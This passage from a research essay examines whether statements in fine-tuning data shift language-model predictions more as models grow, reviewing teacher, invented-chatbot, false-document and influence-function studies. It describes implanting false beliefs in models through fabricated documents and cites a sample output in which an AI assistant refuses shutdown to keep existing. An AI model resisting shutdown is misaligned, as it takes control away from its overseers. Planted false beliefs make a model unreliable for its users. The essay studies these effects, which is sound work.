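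If each run counts as one measurement and every size varies as much as davinci did in those four runs, an average over eight runs has a margin of about ±0.17 nats, and a difference between two sizes has a margin of ±0.24. The gain of 0.21 is within that margin. A line fitted through all four averages uses more of the data and rises by 0.10 ± 0.09 nats per tenfold increase in size, with the margin widening to ±0.14 if the runs vary as much as those of davinci-002. The results are therefore compatible with no growth, but also with growth of almost 0.2 nats per tenfold increase, which would add half a nat between the smallest model and the largest. Meinke and Evans's description, "no clear scaling trends", is about right.

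### Growth in the harder versions of the task

The results are more mixed in the tests that removed shared words from the statements or prompts. The last column shows the change from the smallest model to the largest, divided by the number of tenfold increases in model size.

| Test | Realized statements | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
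| Statements without "male" and "female" | no | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| | yes | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Prompt names the capital | no | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| | yes | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Statements name only cities | no | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| | yes | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The shift was larger in the largest model than in the smallest in all six rows, as it was in both rows of the original task. These eight comparisons are not independent, but their agreement suggests that the shift does grow somewhat with model size, by an average of about 0.06 nats per tenfold increase in size.

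The trend is clearest in the first row, where the shift increases at every step. Without the words "male" and "female", the statements had almost no effect on the smallest model. When the training data also included realized statements, the same model shifted by 0.31 nats, and the trend nearly disappeared. The smallest model could evidently use statements worded differently from the profiles, but it seems to have needed examples of statements and profiles that agreed. Larger models shifted without such examples. The first row is the steepest of the eight, so treating it as typical would be misleading.

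The capital-city test is more informative than it looks from its averages, because it used the same fine-tuned models as the original task. A run that happened to produce a strong shift for Italy probably also produced a fairly strong one for Rome, so chance should affect the ratio of the two less than it affects either number. With realized statements, prompts that named the capital produced 27% or 28% of the original shift in the three smaller GPT-3 models and 58% in the largest. The share also rose from 22% in the smaller Llama-2 model to 41% in the larger one. Without realized statements the pattern is less clear, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model had 67% of a very small original shift.

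Larger models may match capitals to countries more accurately, or they may represent Rome and Italy more similarly. Either way, a statement's effect spread further beyond the country it named as model size increased. When the data included realized statements, the effect on the named country itself barely grew with model size.

### Larger differences between model families

The two Llama-2 models go against the trend in GPT-3. On the original task, the DAE fell from 1.46 nats for the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.99 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and from 1.61 to 1.12 with realized statements. Across the original task and the tests with removed words, the smaller Llama had the larger shift in six of eight comparisons, and both exceptions were in the capital-city test.

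This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the larger model is less than twice as big. If the shift grew with size at the rate seen in GPT-3, it would increase by only about 0.02 nats, far too little to detect in eight runs. The observed drop of 0.47 nats may be due to chance or to the training settings. Meinke and Evans trained both Llamas with the same learning rate, in batches of 128 examples, for four passes through the data. These settings may not suit both sizes equally well.

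Model family mattered much more than size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 shifted by 1.46 nats, about four times as much as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which shifted by 0.36. Differences in original training data or fine-tuning settings could explain the gap. A chart of all six models by size would be hard to interpret because both Llamas shifted far more than a GPT-3 model with more than ten times as many weights.

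### Invented chatbots and the case for growth

Berglund and colleagues found a much steeper increase with the invented chatbots. To compare model sizes, they trained GPT-3 models on paraphrased descriptions of the chatbots, plus 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots that were not in the test. With their standard prompt, average accuracy on the seven tested chatbots was 10% for the smallest model, 14% and 29% for the next two, and 37% for the largest. The largest model had reached 17% with paraphrased descriptions alone.

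Accuracy also rose at every step with four other prompt wordings, and the researchers found the same pattern with a different set of tasks. Accuracy rose little when they put a worked example for another chatbot before the question, although they had expected the example to help. Even the largest model scored 8% or less with it.

The average hides large differences between the seven tasks.

| Chatbot's task | 0.4 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
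|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed sentence | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Give the opposite of an adjective | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| Give a country's calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Name the sentiment of a text | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Extract a name from a text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the smallest model's score came from repeating the sentence "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" from the chatbot's description. Opposites and calling codes account for about 70% of the increase from the smallest model to the largest. With this prompt, no GPT-3 model answered in German as Pangolin, although Pangolin's description was as simple as the others.

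A small model may fail to give a calling code because it doesn't know the code, even if it has learned that the chatbot should give one. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by putting the description in the prompt, along with some worked examples of other instructions. Accuracy on this easier test also increased with model size, so some of the growth in accuracy after fine-tuning reflects a better ability to do the tasks. Models of every size did better on the easier test than after fine-tuning, and the gap was wider for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The researchers found no consistent ratio between the two accuracies and suggested repeating the experiment with much larger models.

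The small models had learned the descriptions, despite their low scores. When asked what a chatbot does, in wordings they had not seen in training, even the smallest models eventually gave the right description, although they needed more paraphrases than the larger ones. They improved much less at acting on the descriptions. This could explain why size matters more for the chatbots than for the teachers. To act as a chatbot, a model has to turn a description into a different kind of output. In the teacher task, even the smallest model could write "Male" or "Female" in the right place, because it had 300 profiles to learn from.

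Two other results give weaker evidence that the shift grows with model size. Berglund and colleagues also tested two Llama-1 models, which averaged about 22% across tasks at 7 billion parameters and 23% at 13 billion. When the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker or another alias, the models had to combine two learned facts. The best model, the larger Llama, got 9% right, and most combinations of model and prompt scored close to zero.

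### False documents at different sizes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether their method would still work on more capable models. They trained models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on documents about six false claims. Two of the claims were egregious, two were technical and two were about past events.

When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about the claims, the share of answers in line with the documents hardly changed with model size, but it was already close to its maximum. The share rose with size in two harder tests. One was a multiple-choice question with a true and a false option. In the other, the prompt described the world in full with and without the false claim, and the model had to choose the more likely description. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from a small amount of fine-tuning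 data.

These rates were measured after training, so a flat line across model sizes does not rule out a shift that grows with size. Suppose a small model chose a false claim 5% of the time before training, and a larger model, which knew the subject better, chose it only 1% of the time. If both chose it 80% of the time afterwards, the log-odds of choosing it would have risen by about 4.3 nats in the small model and 6.0 in the large one.

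The largest Llama 3 model also had an advantage, because Slocum and colleagues developed their method on it. It showed the highest rates, and Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 without written reasoning sometimes scored about 20% lower in the two harder tests. Some of the increase within the Llama family could therefore come from the method suiting the largest model. The increase in the other families is better evidence that the shift grows with size, because the researchers did not adjust the method to them.

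Their results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series look even stronger, with the largest model adopting the false claims most readily. But OpenAI did not offer a way to train these models on plain documents, so the researchers used invented conversations. In one, a user asks for sources on professional baking and the assistant recommends 450°F. This conversation states the claim but also demonstrates how to answer a direct question about it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of statements.

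### What kind of text influences a larger model

There is also evidence that the kind of training text that affects a prediction changes with model size. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated which training texts had made a model's output more likely. An influence function uses the model's gradients to approximate, without retraining, how its weights, and therefore its output, would change if the training set contained slightly more of a given text.

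One of the outputs came from a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with this output but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential texts shared few words with the output but were related to it in meaning. They included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

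This fits the capital-city results, where the largest GPT-3 carried over more of its shift from Italy to Rome. A model influenced mainly by matching words should respond less when the prompt names a city that the statements never mentioned. However, Grosse and colleagues ranked texts by their influence on one output, which doesn't show whether a statement moves a large model further than a small one. A statement could affect a wider range of related prompts and still shift the prediction for each by only half a nat.

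Influence functions also have limits that the retraining experiments avoid. Earlier work found that they poorly matched the effect of actually changing a neural network's training data, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss larger reorganizations of a network during training. The researchers analysed pretraining but not fine-tuning, covered only some of the model's layers, and could search only part of the training data. Even the more abstract influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a training text came in the opposite order.

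### Why accuracy can rise when log-odds do not

Part of the disagreement between the chatbot and teacher results may come from how the researchers measured the effect. A one-nat increase in log-odds raises a probability of 2% to about 5%, but a probability of 20% to about 40%. If larger models start with a higher probability of the right answer, their accuracy will increase more even if the statements shift every model's log-odds by the same amount.

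Suppose that before training on a description, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% and a large model gives it 1%. If the description adds four nats to the log-odds in both models, the probabilities rise to about 5% and 36%. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the large model had learned much more from the description. The difference is even greater if the models always give their most probable answer, because a small model's log-odds can then increase a lot without changing any answer.

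Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, give a real example of accuracy failing to show such effects. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different data sets and measured the loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct text. On most tests, data sets that gave the large models a lower loss did the same for the small ones. On two tests this was true even when the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, so the data changed their probabilities before it improved their answers.

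That study reports correlations between whole data sets rather than the effects of stated facts. The correlation would have been just as high if every change in loss had been twice as big in the large models as in the small ones. The study therefore supports the idea that measuring accuracy can miss an effect in small models, but it doesn't show whether the effect grows with model size.

Measuring the probability of the right answer before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the chatbot trend remains in log-odds. Berglund and colleagues give the accuracy before fine-tuning only for the largest GPT-3. Their averages also can't be converted into nats, because an average of 37% combines tasks the model nearly always gets right with tasks it never gets right.

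### Statements that meet resistance

The other obvious difference is that the training data in the teacher task contained conflicting evidence. The profiles were evidence for men in exactly the countries where some statements predicted women. In the chatbot task, nothing in the training data suggested that Pangolin should answer in English, although the model's general habits did. If larger models learn both the statements and the pattern in the profiles more thoroughly, the two effects could cancel out and leave the DAE unchanged.

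Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found two opposing trends with model size, though they tested statements in the prompt rather than in fine-tuning data. They put a false sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before the words "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much it raised the model's score for "Munich". Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, the increase fell from 9.69 nats at 111 million weights to 2.30 at 13 billion. When the added text was an unrelated word such as "Calculator", the increase in that word's score grew from 0.82 to 1.97 nats. A second model family, Pythia, showed the same trends.

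Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy words from the prompt more strongly but are also better at rejecting claims that contradict what they learned in training. When a claim is false, the tendency to reject it outweighs the tendency to copy. This is an interpretation of the models' outputs, since the researchers did not examine the networks' internal workings.

Something similar could keep the teacher results flat across model sizes, but two findings make this doubtful. All the GPT-3 models roughly reproduced the 80% and 20% shares for unseen countries, which gives no sign that the larger ones had learned the pattern much more firmly. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, larger models accepted false claims at least as often as smaller ones, even though the claims contradicted what the models had learned earlier. Thousands of documents repeating a claim may change a model's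 weights even if the model rejects that claim in a prompt.

Separate results for the Asian countries would be a more direct test, but Meinke and Evans don't give them. If conflict between statements and profiles prevents growth, the shift should increase with model size for the Asian countries and stay flat for the countries where the two disagree.

A new experiment would also need more recent models. Meinke and Evans included demonstrations that oppose the documents, but tested only models from 2023 or earlier. Slocum and colleagues' comparison includes models from 2025 but has no such demonstrations. Repeating the teacher task on several sizes of one recent family would test opposing demonstrations on recent models, provided there were enough runs. If the results varied as much as davinci's, measuring the difference between two sizes to within 0.1 nats would take about 46 runs for each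 size, compared with the eight that Meinke and Evans had.
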